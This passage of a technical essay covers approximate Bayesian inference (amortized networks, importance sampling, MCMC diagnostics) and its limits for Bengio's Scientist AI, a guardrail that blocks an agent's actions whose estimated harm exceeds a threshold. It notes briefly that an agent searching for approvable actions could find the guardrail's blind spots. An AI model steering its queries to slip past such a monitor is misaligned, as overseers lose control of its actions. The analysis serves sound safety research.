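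In the wet-lawn example, the network might first choose whether it rained and then whether the sprinkler was on. The scores are 0.06 for both, 0.14 for rain only and 0.24 for sprinkler only. At zero loss, C is 0.44 and the network chooses rain with probability 0.2/0.44. If it chooses rain, it includes the sprinkler with probability 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. If it doesn't choose rain, it always includes the sprinkler. In a large problem, training can't visit every object, so the network has to generalise to the rest.

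MCMC starts from the same scores, but the walk that began with Alice owning both logins needed a million steps to reach the arrangement where Bob owned both. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) argues that a network can use the modes it has already visited to predict where others are, provided the problem has some structure for the network to learn. For instance, after training on many pairs of logins that turned out to share an owner, a network might propose Bob for both without passing through the improbable split arrangements. Experiments in generating molecules appear to support the argument. Without such structure, the network has nothing to generalise from, and finding modes is as hard as before.

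### The amortization gap

An inference network uses the same parameters for every observation, so its answer for a particular observation is usually worse than one found by optimising for that observation alone. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured this gap in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder has two neural networks. The decoder is the model, which turns a short list of unseen numbers into an image. The encoder is the inference network, which takes an image and returns a distribution q over the numbers that might have produced it.

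Let q* be the best distribution for a given image in the family from which the encoder chooses. The total inference error, measured with the evidence lower bound from the previous section, then splits in two:

log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)]

The first bracket is the *approximation gap*, which arises because the family is too simple. The second is the *amortization gap*, which arises from using one network for all images instead of running a new search for each.

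To find q*, Cremer and colleagues set the encoder's answer aside and optimised the distribution for each image separately until the bound stopped improving. The remaining quantity, log p(x), is intractable, so they computed two lower bounds on it by sampling and took the higher. They checked the sampling on simulated images, where an upper bound is available too. The upper and lower bounds agreed to within 0.1 nats for the two easier data sets and 1 nat for the hardest. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms.)

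| Training images | Approximation gap, nats | Amortization gap, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

These figures are for the usual family, in which the unseen numbers are independent. A gap of 1.34 nats means that the encoder's lower bound on the probability of an image was typically about a quarter of the best the family allowed. With a gap of 37.47 nats, it was smaller than the best by a factor of about 2 × 10^16. Amortization accounted for more of the error on harder images.

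Enlarging the encoder from 200 to 500 units per layer cut the amortization gap on images of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. But larger encoders overfitted, so their answers were noticeably worse on images outside the training set. Overfitting should matter less when a model can simulate as many fresh training examples as the developers' budget allows.

The approximation gaps in the table may be smaller than those well-founded AI would face. Cremer and colleagues found that the decoder, which learns alongside the encoder, adjusts so that its true posterior has a shape the encoder can express. A model of medical diagnosis can't adjust this way, because it has to represent which diseases actually cause a cough. All these networks were tiny by present standards, so the sizes of the gaps are less informative than the finding that amortization can be the larger source of error.

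### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has made the most ambitious case for amortized inference. His early sketch, *AI Scientists*, pointed out that a network only has to generate theories compatible with the data one at a time, with the right probabilities, rather than list them all.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a design called Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One network, the *world model*, generates theories made up of statements about the world and the causal links between them. It is meant to generate each theory with a probability equal to the theory's posterior, starting from a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. A second network, the *inference machine*, answers questions by approximating the average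 of all the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability.

One intended use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, the inference machine estimates the chance of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold, much like the auditor's one per cent rule. Averaging over theories matters here because relying on a single theory can miss a risk. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and only one predicts harm, with a probability of 10 per cent. Bayesian inference averages the two and gives 5 per cent. Ordinary training doesn't require a network to keep both theories, so the network may settle on the one that predicts no harm and report no risk.

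The argument for using a neural network starts with an analogy to the game of Go, in which the rules are the world model. The rules fit on a page of code. Perfect play follows from them but is far too hard to compute, and even good play takes a large neural network. Bengio and colleagues think this gap between simple rules and difficult computation is general. The laws of physics are also short, but predicting a molecule's behaviour from them takes a computationally intensive simulation or a large network trained on a lot of data.

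If the world model is short compared with the inference machine, a learner needs real data only to identify the world model. The world model can then generate practically unlimited examples for training the inference machine, much as AlphaGo became superhuman by playing against itself instead of only copying experts. These examples can include dangerous situations that are rare in real records. A language model trained end to end doesn't separate the world model from inference, and has to learn everything from text that people wrote.

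Bengio and colleagues considered MCMC for the inference machine and rejected it as slow and often inaccurate, because it has trouble moving between modes. They also claim that a neural network's inference error can be reduced with computing power alone. The exact posterior is the only perfect solution to the training objective, and examples require only computing time, so progress is "only limited by computation, not by data", though more data might still improve the theories.

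That property is attractive, but it belongs to the perfect solution to the training problem. Training may not reach that solution, and Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice it won't. The Go analogy has a similar weakness. AlphaGo beat the best human players, but that doesn't tell us how far it was from perfect play. A guardrail's estimate has to be close to the correct probability, and an estimate that is better than people's may still not be close enough.

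Limited computing power also affects which theories the system favours. To judge a theory, the system must estimate how probable the theory makes the data, and this estimate often needs the inference machine too. If inference under a theory takes a lot of computation, the machine will probably underestimate how well the theory fits the data. Bengio and colleagues see this as the reason science has chemistry and biology as well as quantum physics, since each gives usable answers about systems too large for the level below. This account is plausible, and it means an inference error can become a modelling error, because a true theory could lose most of its probability if the machine can't work out its consequences.

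### Missing modes

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio sorts the errors of a neural network trained to do Bayesian inference into three classes. The network can miss a mode, meaning a theory with high posterior probability. It can include a spurious mode, meaning a theory that the data do not support. Or it can find the right theories but assign them slightly wrong probabilities.

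Suppose an action is safe under theory A, which has probability 0.6, but has a 10 per cent chance of injuring someone under theory B, which has probability 0.4. Under a spurious theory C, the chance of injury is 50 per cent.

| Network's belief | Estimated chance of injury |
|---|---|
| Exact: A 0.6, B 0.4 | 4% |
| Slightly wrong: A 0.65, B 0.35 | 3.5% |
| Spurious mode: A 0.3, B 0.2, C 0.5 | 27% |
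| Missing mode: A 1 | 0 |

With a limit of one per cent, only the missing mode results in the action being allowed. Bengio therefore considers missing modes the serious danger. He worries much less about spurious modes because they tend to make the machine too cautious.

A spurious theory can also make the estimated risk too low. If it predicted safety and took nine-tenths of the probability, B would be left with 0.04 and the estimated chance of injury would fall to 0.4 per cent. But this error is easy to find, because the network would generate the bad theory nine times out of ten and comparing it with the data would expose it.

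Such checks don't expose a missing mode, because the network almost never generates it. In the wet lawn example, suppose a GFlowNet always outputs "sprinkler only" and has set C to 0.24. It misses every world with rain, and those worlds hold 45 per cent of the posterior. Training on its own samples will never correct this, because its loss on the only world it generates is exactly zero.

Bengio proposes several remedies for missing modes. One is to train also on theories from a second, more exploratory generator. GFlowNet objectives allow this because their loss can be computed for a theory from any source. Another is to make the system evaluate every theory that people have written down. These theories would also start with an advantage, because citing a published theory takes few bits. For example, a reference number for one document among a billion needs only 30 bits. Any modes still missing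 would then be theories that humans have missed too.

A third remedy is to have the network generate theories on the assumption that the action causes harm, then check whether any of them is plausible. If a good search finds no plausible theory, that is some reassurance. A proof that none exists would be much better, and Bengio's collaborator David Dalrymple has proposed looking for such proofs.

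Reading the scientific literature seems likely to help with general theories, but the risk of a particular action usually depends on particular facts, such as which of 600 diseases a patient has or whether Bob owns both logins. No library lists the possibilities for these facts, and their combinations make inference hard. Exploration isn't guaranteed to find them all either. Bengio and colleagues compare it to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, and they concede that only visiting every spot would be certain to find every mountain.

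### Computational uncertainty

Slightly wrong probabilities are more acceptable if the machine can estimate roughly how wrong they may be. Statisticians usually give an estimate a margin of error because they have too little data. An inference network may need one even when the data settle the question, because it has not done enough computation. Bengio and colleagues call this *computational uncertainty*. In the hardness construction with the formula φ, the exact posterior for A is either zero or close to one, but a machine that hasn't solved φ should express uncertainty between the two.

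Under the Scientist AI proposal, the network would report an interval for each probability, so that the guardrail can use the upper end of the interval when judging harm. If the estimated chance of harm is 0.6 per cent and the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent, the guardrail should refuse the action under a one per cent limit, because 1.4 exceeds it. The system could also spend more time on the question. AlphaGo improved on its network's initial estimates by searching ahead, and Scientist AI would generate explanations and arguments until the interval was narrow enough to decide.

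These intervals are a remedy for local errors, as Bengio and colleagues say. A network that estimates its error from the theories it has examined will not widen the interval to account for a theory it has never generated. The GFlowNet that no longer generates theories involving rain would detect no error, so it would report the wrong answer with a narrow interval.

### What no amount of training can achieve

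The hardness theorems limit only what polynomial-time training can achieve, and a developer might be willing to spend years training a network that needs to be trained only once. But a variation on the construction with φ gives strong evidence that no amount of training could store the answers to all the hard cases in a network of reasonable size.

In the original construction, each formula had its own model. Here the model must stay the same, so that one network can train on it in advance, and the formula must appear only in the evidence. We consider 3-SAT formulas in which each clause contains three different variables, with or without "not". With n variables there are 8 × n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible clauses, which is 79,040 for 40 variables. The model works as follows:

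1. Flip a fair coin for each of the n variables.
2. Flip another fair coin, and let A be the event that it lands heads.
3. Flip 2n more coins.
4. Give every possible clause a sensor. It reads "yes" if A occurs and the clause is true, or if A does not occur and all 2n coins land heads. Otherwise it reads "no".

To test whether a formula φ has a solution, one enters "yes" for the sensors of φ's clauses and leaves the other sensors unobserved. These readings occur exactly when the evidence in the original construction holds, so the posterior probability of A is again zero if φ has no solution and at least 8/9 if it has one. An inference network whose error was always below 0.4 would therefore decide whether every such formula with n variables has a solution.

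The complexity class *P/poly* contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time given a polynomial-length "advice" string. The advice may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself, and there is no limit on how long it takes to prepare. The parameters of a trained network are advice of this kind. So if accurate inference networks of polynomial size existed for every input size, all of NP would lie in P/poly.

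Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if NP were in P/poly, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse to its second level. The first level includes NP, the problems of deciding whether a solution exists. The second includes problems such as deciding whether some move is good against every possible reply, and higher levels add further rounds of moves and replies. If the hierarchy collapsed, those further rounds would add no difficulty. Most complexity theorists think this very unlikely, although nobody has ruled it out. Assuming that the hierarchy does not collapse is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

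Extra computation at run time doesn't avoid the result if the total time remains polynomial. Letting the network make random choices doesn't avoid it either, because the advice could include a sequence of choices that works for every input of a given size. Amortized inference can therefore help only on typical inputs, meaning those that resemble the network's training data.

In the same model, a network can have an excellent training score and still be wrong on other cases. Suppose there are 40 variables, and in each simulated run the network sees the readings of a random selection of sensors. It learns to answer "A is almost certain" whenever all the readings are "yes". A run contradicts this rule only if A fails and 80 coins land heads, which happens about once in 2 × 10^24 runs. The training loss from this rule is therefore practically zero, but the network gives the wrong answer for every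 formula that has no solution.

Whether such inputs matter depends on where they come from. Weather observations aren't selected to confuse a forecaster, but a guardrail's queries come from an agent that may be searching for actions that get approved. That search could lead to the inputs on which the network is wrong.

### Margins and abstention

Bengio's group has since answered the objection that exact inference is intractable. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a July paper from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) claim accuracy only in the limit of ever more data and computation. Short of that limit, they rely on conservative margins and on withholding an answer when the uncertainty is large.

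The claims also concern typical queries. The paper assumes that, as training continues, the share of deployment queries on which the network's error exceeds a shrinking threshold falls to zero. Serious overconfidence therefore becomes rare. For example, the share of queries on which the network gives a probability below 1 per cent when the exact posterior is above 2 per cent also tends to zero. Bengio and colleagues say that some overconfident answers may remain after any finite amount of training. Their position is compatible with the limit on precomputation because they do not promise accuracy on every input.

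A guardrail can allow for the network's error by leaving a margin below its risk limit. If the error is at most 0.4 percentage points on nearly all queries, a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent should approve only actions whose estimated risk is below 0.6 per cent. For the rest, it can decline to answer and trigger a safe fallback. The design also includes an "Explainer", a component that suggests unseen facts relevant to a query. The network can evaluate several sets of these facts and average the results, which should reduce the error before the guardrail decides.

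This policy is reasonable for a machine with an accurate measure of its error, but the paper leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work. It also doesn't cover adversarial queries or corrections for finite computation. Its main safety theorem doesn't address this uncertainty, because it concerns errors that combine to bring about a harmful outcome, and the paper sets aside honest mistakes caused by a lack of computation.

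In the meantime, tests can miss errors, as the sensor example shows. A developer who tested that network on millions of simulated queries would find almost no error and set a tiny margin. But given a formula that has no solution, the network would still give A a probability close to 1, so the guardrail would not abstain.

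## The case for letting a network propose answers and the model check them

The sensor network at the end of the previous section gives A a probability close to 1 even when the formula has no solution. Suppose it instead had to output a complete explanation of the readings, with a value for every coin. If A occurred, every sensor can read "yes" only if the coins satisfy every clause, which is impossible when the formula has no solution. The model therefore gives the readings a probability of zero under any coin values the network proposes alongside A, and a computer can confirm this by checking the clauses one at a time. The guardrail could then abstain, because none of the proposed explanations is possible.

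The fifth response to intractability relies on checks of this kind. A network proposes possible causes, and the model scores each one. As with proposals in MCMC, a poor network slows the calculation without changing the answer it converges to, so we don't have to trust the network. If this works, well-founded AI can have much of the speed of a neural network while a readable model still determines the machine's conclusions.

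### Weighting the proposals

Write z for a complete setting of the unseen causes, x for the observation, and q(z | x) for the probability that the network proposes z after seeing x. *Importance sampling* draws many proposals and gives each one the weight

w(z) = p(z) × p(x | z) / q(z | x)

The model is used to compute the numerator of each proposal's weight, which is the prior times the likelihood. Dividing by q, the probability that the network proposes z, corrects for how often z is proposed. To estimate the posterior probability of a statement, the machine adds up the weights of the proposals in which the statement is true and divides by the total weight of all the proposals.

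For the wet lawn, suppose a badly trained network proposes "sprinkler only" 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two worlds 10 per cent of the time. A typical run of 1,000 draws looks like this:

| World | Draws | Prior × likelihood | Weight of each draw | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 100 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Rain only | 100 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 140 |
| Sprinkler only | 800 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 240 |

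The proposals alone give rain a probability of 0.2. Weighting them gives 200/440, or about 0.45, which is the exact answer. The average weight, 0.44, is P(wet).

As the number of draws grows, the weighted answer converges to the exact posterior for any network whose q is above zero wherever the posterior is. The network from the previous section that always outputs "sprinkler only" does not meet this condition, so more draws would not help.

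The weights also measure how well the proposals fit. The *effective sample size* is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the table it is 440²/304, or about 637, so the 1,000 draws are about as informative as that many draws from the exact posterior, and the *sample efficiency* is 64 per cent. But the network that never proposes rain has an efficiency of 100 per cent, because its weights are all equal.

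Metropolis–Hastings uses the same weight and places the same condition on q. If the network's proposals do not depend on the walk's current state, the acceptance ratio for a move from z to z′ reduces to w(z′)/w(z). The algorithm always accepts a move from "sprinkler only" to "rain only", and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.3/1.4, or about 0.21.

If we know the largest possible weight, w_max, we can also bound the mixing time. From any world, the walk goes next to z′ with probability at least q(z′) × w(z′)/w_max. Over all worlds this adds up to P(evidence)/w_max, which is 0.44/1.4, or about 0.31, for the lawn. Each step therefore leaves at most 69 per cent of the starting point's influence, and after 13 steps less than one per cent remains. But in a large model nobody knows w_max, because the largest weight may belong to a world that the network almost never proposes.

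### Learned proposals for probabilistic programs

*Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2016) applied this method to languages that don't restrict the programs people can write. A program in such a language can make a different number of random choices on each run, as the Sybil program does after it draws the number of people. The method trains a network on simulated runs before any real observation arrives, much as a compiler translates a program before it runs.

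To answer a question, the machine runs the program again, but draws each random choice from a distribution that the network supplies. The run's weight starts at 1. Each choice multiplies the weight by the program's probability for the chosen value divided by the network's probability for it, and each observation multiplies the weight by the likelihood. If the program gives rain a probability of 0.2 and the network gives it 0.5, drawing rain multiplies the weight by 0.4.

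Gen, a probabilistic programming system developed at MIT, lets users build their own inference algorithms from ready-made parts, an approach called programmable inference. *Using probabilistic programs as proposals* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2018) describes proposals that are themselves probabilistic programs and can contain neural networks. Its example fits a line to data with outliers. A standard heuristic finds a promising line by trying small subsets of the points, and a neural network models how far the right answer might be from that line. The heuristic has no statistical justification of its own, but the weights or the acceptance step preserve convergence to the posterior.

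Custom proposals carry a risk. The Metropolis–Hastings ratio includes the probability of the reverse move, and a mistake in that term makes the walk converge to the wrong distribution instead of just slowing it down. Gen reduces this risk by computing the acceptance probability automatically, as its developers explain in *Automating Involutive MCMC using Probabilistic and Differentiable Programming* (2020). *Inferring Signaling Pathways with Probabilistic Programming* (2020) describes using Gen to study how signals travel inside cells. The walk adds or removes direct causes according to rules chosen largely for convenience. The user only had to supply a function that returns the reverse of each move, and Gen computed the probabilities.

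An auditor can therefore check one shared library instead of every user's algebra. But someone still has to design the proposal, and *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) notes that programmable inference can be challenging for beginners.

### Gravitational waves

When two black holes merge, they send out ripples in space that the LIGO and Virgo detectors record as a faint signal in noise. Fifteen numbers describe a merger, including the masses, the spins and the position in the sky. A waveform model based on general relativity predicts the signal for any values of these numbers. Physicists treat the noise as Gaussian, so a computer can evaluate the likelihood from a formula.

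In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) trained a network called DINGO to propose settings, then weighted 100,000 proposals for each of 42 mergers. The median sample efficiency was 10.9 per cent with one waveform model and 4.4 per cent with a slower one. With the slower model, DINGO and the weighting together took about ten hours per merger on 64 processor cores, while an ordinary sampler would have needed several months.

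For one early merger, DINGO's unweighted answer differed noticeably from that of a long MCMC run. The largest discrepancy for any parameter was 0.053 nats on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Weighting reduced the largest discrepancy to about 0.002 nats, roughly the level at which specialists treat two results as indistinguishable. Dax and colleagues also repeated the weighting with proposals based on another sampler's output and obtained almost the same estimate of P(evidence). They took this as a sign, though not proof, that DINGO had not missed part of the posterior.

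The failures showed up as low efficiency. For one event the efficiency was 0.1 per cent with one waveform model and 0.4 per cent with the other. The recording of that event contains a burst of detector noise, and both models may describe the merger poorly. A recording with a noise burst and no merger gave about 0.001 per cent. The researchers also attacked the network by constructing artificial data for which it returned nearly the same posterior as for a real merger. The efficiency was 1.48 per cent for the real data and 0.006 per cent for the artificial data.

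In that attack, the network's proposals did not fit the data, and weights expose that kind of error. Someone trying to fool a guardrail would want data for which the proposals fit well but leave out a harmful alternative. Dax and colleagues also tried something closer to this. They made small changes to the data to shift or cut off part of DINGO's posterior, but the posterior barely moved. They attribute this robustness to noise in the training data and to a first layer built from clean signals, so other networks may be less robust.

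They also argue that training on simulated examples, with the loss described in the previous section, ensures that "secondary modes are not missed". But in their supplement they say that DINGO occasionally undersamples parts of the posterior, and that a small number of draws may miss those parts entirely. When that happens, the estimate of P(evidence) and its stated margin of error are both too small.

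Three later systems use the same correction. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2024) extends it to neutron stars, whose signals last far longer. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (Kofler, Dax and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that still works when a detector is offline. *BilbyFlow* (Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues, 2026) adds learned proposals to a widely used analysis package. *Evidence for eccentricity in the population of binary black holes* (2024) uses weighted DINGO results to look for black holes on elongated orbits.

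| System | Applied to | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| DINGO with weights, 2022 | 42 black-hole mergers | median 10.9% or 4.4% |
| DINGO-BNS, 2024 | real and simulated neutron-star mergers | averages from 31% to 48.5% |
| DINGO-T1, 2025 | 48 black-hole mergers | median 4.2% |
| BilbyFlow, 2026 | 38 black-hole mergers | median 7% |

The systems analysed different data, so these figures are not a ranking. In simulations, DINGO-T1's median efficiency was 26.9 per cent with one detector but only 3.3 per cent with three. More evidence narrows the posterior, which makes it harder for a network to propose good samples. That is discouraging for an AI meant to use all the information it has. DINGO-BNS is so efficient, and takes only about a second, partly because physicists used their knowledge of neutron stars to simplify the data for each event.

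BilbyFlow's results fit the claim that a poor network only slows the computation. Pinchbeck and colleagues regard an efficiency above one per cent as good, and 29 of the 38 events exceeded that threshold. Collecting 10,000 effective samples took three minutes for the best event and 35 hours for the worst.

The likelihood can also be wrong. Kofler and colleagues report that the 2022 study mishandled a factor in its likelihood. They think the error probably lowered the efficiencies, but weighting also pulls the answer towards the posterior that the faulty formula implies. Pinchbeck and colleagues found that their weighted posteriors were slightly overconfident in the tails on real detector noise, which is not exactly Gaussian. Both errors are in the model rather than in inference, and it helps that other physicists can inspect the likelihood formula.

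### A hypothesis proposed once in a million draws

*Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) says that a neural posterior can be checked and corrected using the likelihood, as long as the proposals cover the true posterior and the effective sample size is adequate. A machine can appear to meet both conditions and still be badly wrong.

Suppose a hypothesis H has posterior probability 0.1 and predicts that an action will certainly injure someone, while every other hypothesis predicts no injury. The exact risk is 10 per cent, ten times the auditor's limit. The network proposes H once in a million draws and proposes the other hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Since q(H) is above zero, the weighted answer will converge to 10 per cent as the number of draws grows.

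The machine makes 10,000 draws. The chance that H appears among them is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about one per cent. Relative to P(evidence), a proposal of H has weight 0.1/0.000001 = 100,000, and any other proposal has weight 0.9.

| | H does not appear (99% of runs) | H appears once (1% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported risk | 0 | 92% |
| Sample efficiency | 100% | 0.01% |

In nearly every run, the machine reports no risk and its weights look perfect. The rare run that finds H has such low efficiency that an engineer might discard the result as unreliable.

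Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that if each draw lands in an event with probability q, the estimate of q after n draws is exactly zero with probability (1 − q)^n. So n must be much larger than 1/q, which here is a million.

A well-known theorem seems to suggest a far smaller number. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in many settings roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) draws are both necessary and sufficient, where p is the posterior. In this example

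KL(p‖q) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.06 nats

and exp(1.06) is about 3. Three draws are obviously not enough. The short formula applies when the logarithm of p/q is usually close to its mean, and the KL divergence is that mean. Here the logarithm is 11.5 with probability 0.1 and about −0.1 with probability 0.9, so it is never near 1.06.

The full theorem allows for this spread. Its upper bound on the error includes a term for the chance that the logarithm is far above its mean, and in this example that term does not vanish until n reaches about 3.5 billion. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their bounds may not be tight. They also prove a version for a particular event, which uses the posterior given that the event is true. For H, the divergence is then ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and the formula gives a million draws. Beh and colleagues refined this version into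 an exact condition for the estimate to converge.

The version for a particular event is useful only if somebody knows which event to worry about. But if somebody can name H, the machine can score it directly, even if the network doesn't propose it. The danger comes from hypotheses that nobody has thought of and that the network almost never proposes. Of Bengio's three classes of error, weighting removes spurious modes and corrects slightly wrong probabilities, but it doesn't recover missing modes.

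Training may not remove these blind spots either. The blind spot adds only 1.06 nats to the network's loss on this observation. If such observations make up one in a thousand of the simulated examples, removing it would lower the average loss by about 0.001 nats.

A designer could draw one proposal in ten from the prior, which gives every explanation the model allows some chance of being proposed. Out of 10,000 proposals, about 1,000 would then come from the prior, and an explanation with a prior probability of one in a hundred would appear among them about ten times. In a large model, though, a complete explanation may have a prior probability of less than one in a trillion, and those 1,000 draws would almost certainly miss it.

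Bengio's idea of generating theories on the assumption that the action causes harm would probably work better, because the weights correct for any excess of harmful proposals. Suppose half the draws come from a second network that does this, and one in a hundred of its proposals is H. H then appears about 50 times in 10,000 draws, and the reported risk is usually within one or two percentage points of 10 per cent. The second network can be very inaccurate, as long as it occasionally proposes H.

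In a large model, checking can take too many draws even when the network has no blind spot. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example that amounts to proposing independent coin flips with the wrong bias. If each of N yes-or-no causes has posterior probability 0.6 and the network proposes it with probability 0.5, the divergence is about 0.02 nats per cause. The number of draws needed is then around 7 for 100 causes but roughly half a billion for 1,000, give or take a factor of several hundred. Low efficiency would reveal the problem, but the machine would still have no answer.

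### When the likelihood is also an estimate

Weighting requires the machine to compute p(x | z). It can do this in the gravitational-wave studies, where the fifteen numbers leave only the noise unknown, and in a probabilistic program, where z fixes every random choice. A broad theory leaves much more unknown. For example, the theory that a drug damages the liver leaves open which patients took it as prescribed, which had another disease, and which records contain mistakes. To compute the probability of a hospital's records under that theory, the machine has to add up all these possibilities, which is another intractable sum.

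Under the Scientist AI proposal, the inference machine would estimate such likelihoods. One neural network would then score another's proposals, and the weights would converge to whatever posterior the scoring network's estimates imply.

Small errors in the estimates can have large effects, because the likelihood of a data set is a product over its records. If the network underestimates the probability of each record under the harmful theory by 0.1 per cent, the errors multiply to a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 records. If the theory's true posterior probability were 0.1, it would then appear to be about one in 200,000. Tests on individual records would be unlikely to detect an error of 0.1 per cent, more proposals would not correct it, and the sample efficiency could be high despite it.

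*AI and World Models* argues that a safety case has to take the form "It does not matter what the neural net does, as long as" some outer component keeps control, and that engineers must build this component from symbolic AI or conventional software so that they can prove things about it. Weighting with a formula for the likelihood meets this requirement, but a neural likelihood would put another network that nobody can analyse inside the outer component.

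The machine can avoid neural likelihoods by having the network propose the missing details too, so that every proposal is a complete world that the model can score. This restores the guarantee but increases the number of causes. With one unseen yes-or-no fact for each of 10,000 patients, and proposals as inaccurate as the biased coins, the theorem implies around 10^87 draws. If the patients are independent given the theory, the machine can sum over each patient's details separately and avoid most of this computation. Such independence is unlikely in a theory about a whole society or economy.

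### Keeping the correction and leaving it out

Two systems from 2026 made opposite choices about the correction. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained one network that takes a description of a model as well as the observations. The network returns a Gaussian approximation in about 15 milliseconds. Importance sampling can then refine the approximation, because the description lists the prior and the type of likelihood for each observation, so the importance weights can always be computed.

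Ko and Domke used up to 500 million proposals per task on 12 real-data regression and classification tasks. The weighted answers took about 2 to 10 seconds and were closer to the reference from a long MCMC run than any competing method's answers were at the largest budget tested. On models with more observations than the network was trained on, the correction lowered the average error from 0.027 to 0.0013, while the best competitors reached 0.0025 and took much longer.

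Results were worse for models with more unseen quantities than those in training. Weighting improved the estimated averages but worsened the estimates of how the quantities vary together, as would be expected if a few heavily weighted proposals dominated the total. An MCMC method was the most accurate on these models but took about five minutes per task instead of a quarter of a second.

*Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that updates one block of variables at a time, as Gibbs sampling does, but uses a trained network for some of the updates. The sampler does not correct the network's proposals with weights or an acceptance step, because those require densities that may be slow or impossible to compute. It can therefore handle models that a corrected sampler cannot, but it is no longer guaranteed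 to converge to the posterior.

The error after t sweeps through the variables is provably at most √(tD/2), where D is the network's average error per sweep in nats. With D = 0.0001, the bound is 0.7 percentage points after one sweep, 10 after 200, and 100 after 20,000, when it guarantees nothing. Another proof shows that the long-run distribution of the sweeps can be almost entirely wrong even when D is arbitrarily small.

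For example, suppose the walk enters a certain region once in a million sweeps. With exact updates, it has an even chance of leaving at each sweep, so it spends about two millionths of its time there. If the network's errors inside the region make the walk leave only once in a billion sweeps, it spends 99.9 per cent of its time there in the long run. This adds only about 0.00002 nats to the average error, because the region has so little posterior probability. A run of 10,000 sweeps would probably never enter the region, so a longer run is more likely to go wrong. An acceptance step would keep the long-run share correct by rejecting nearly all moves into the region.

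Stevenson and colleagues report that such errors are less of a concern in practice and that longer training reduces them. They tested their sampler on a model of 256,416 pupils' mathematics results, with 21,757 unknown quantities, and compared its samples with those from exact Gibbs sampling. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart was right 50.8 per cent of the time on the model's overall parameters, hardly better than chance, but 76.4 per cent of the time on all the unknowns together. Exact Gibbs sampling was possible because every exact update in this model has a formula, and it was ten times faster than their sampler. In a second test, they modelled bicycle hire at 1,427 stations in New York, but compared the sampler with a standard MCMC program on at most 200 of them.

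## Can a serious inference error be detected?

Stevenson and colleagues could measure their sampler's error because their model also allowed exact Gibbs sampling. When a machine has to approximate, its designers usually have no exact answer to compare against, so they need indirect evidence that the approximation is good. They can look for warning signs in the answer, or test the algorithm on simulated cases whose causes they know. For some models they can also compute upper and lower bounds on the exact answer.

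### R-hat and the mode that no walk visits

Engineers usually check an MCMC run by starting several random walks in different places and seeing whether they agree. The standard measure of agreement is R-hat, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. For one unknown quantity, let W be the average variance within a walk and V the variance of the walks' averages. For long walks,

R-hat = √((W + V) / W)

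If the walks agree, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1.

Suppose the evidence fits two explanations equally well. The pressure in a tank is near 0 under one and near 4 under the other, with a variance of 1 in each case. The sampling walks are too slow to cross between these two modes.

| Position of four walks | Averages | R-hat |
|---|---|---|
| Two in each mode | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 2.52 |
| Three near 0, one near 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2.24 |
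| All near 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

In the last row R-hat is perfect, although the walks have missed half of the posterior probability. If each walk is equally likely to end up in either mode, all four end up in the same mode one time in eight. Missing a mode is much more likely if few starting points lead to it. If each walk has a one per cent chance of finding it, four walks all miss it 96 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it takes about 300 walks. A walk's chance of finding a mode depends on where it starts, so a mode can be hard to find even if it holds most of the posterior probability.

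R-hat can also miss disagreements between the walks it does compare. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, simulated sets of four walks in which one had only a third of the others' variance, as if it had not reached the extremes. In a thousand repetitions, the traditional R-hat never reached 1.1, the usual threshold for concern. Their improved version compares the values' ranks and their distances from the middle, and it detects the faulty walk. They recommend at least four walks and a threshold of 1.01.

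Vehtari and colleagues also warn that R-hat normally concerns a quantity's average, so it provides little information about rare events. An auditor could apply R-hat directly to the statement "somebody gets hurt". But if no walk ever visits a world where that happens, W and V are both zero and R-hat is undefined.

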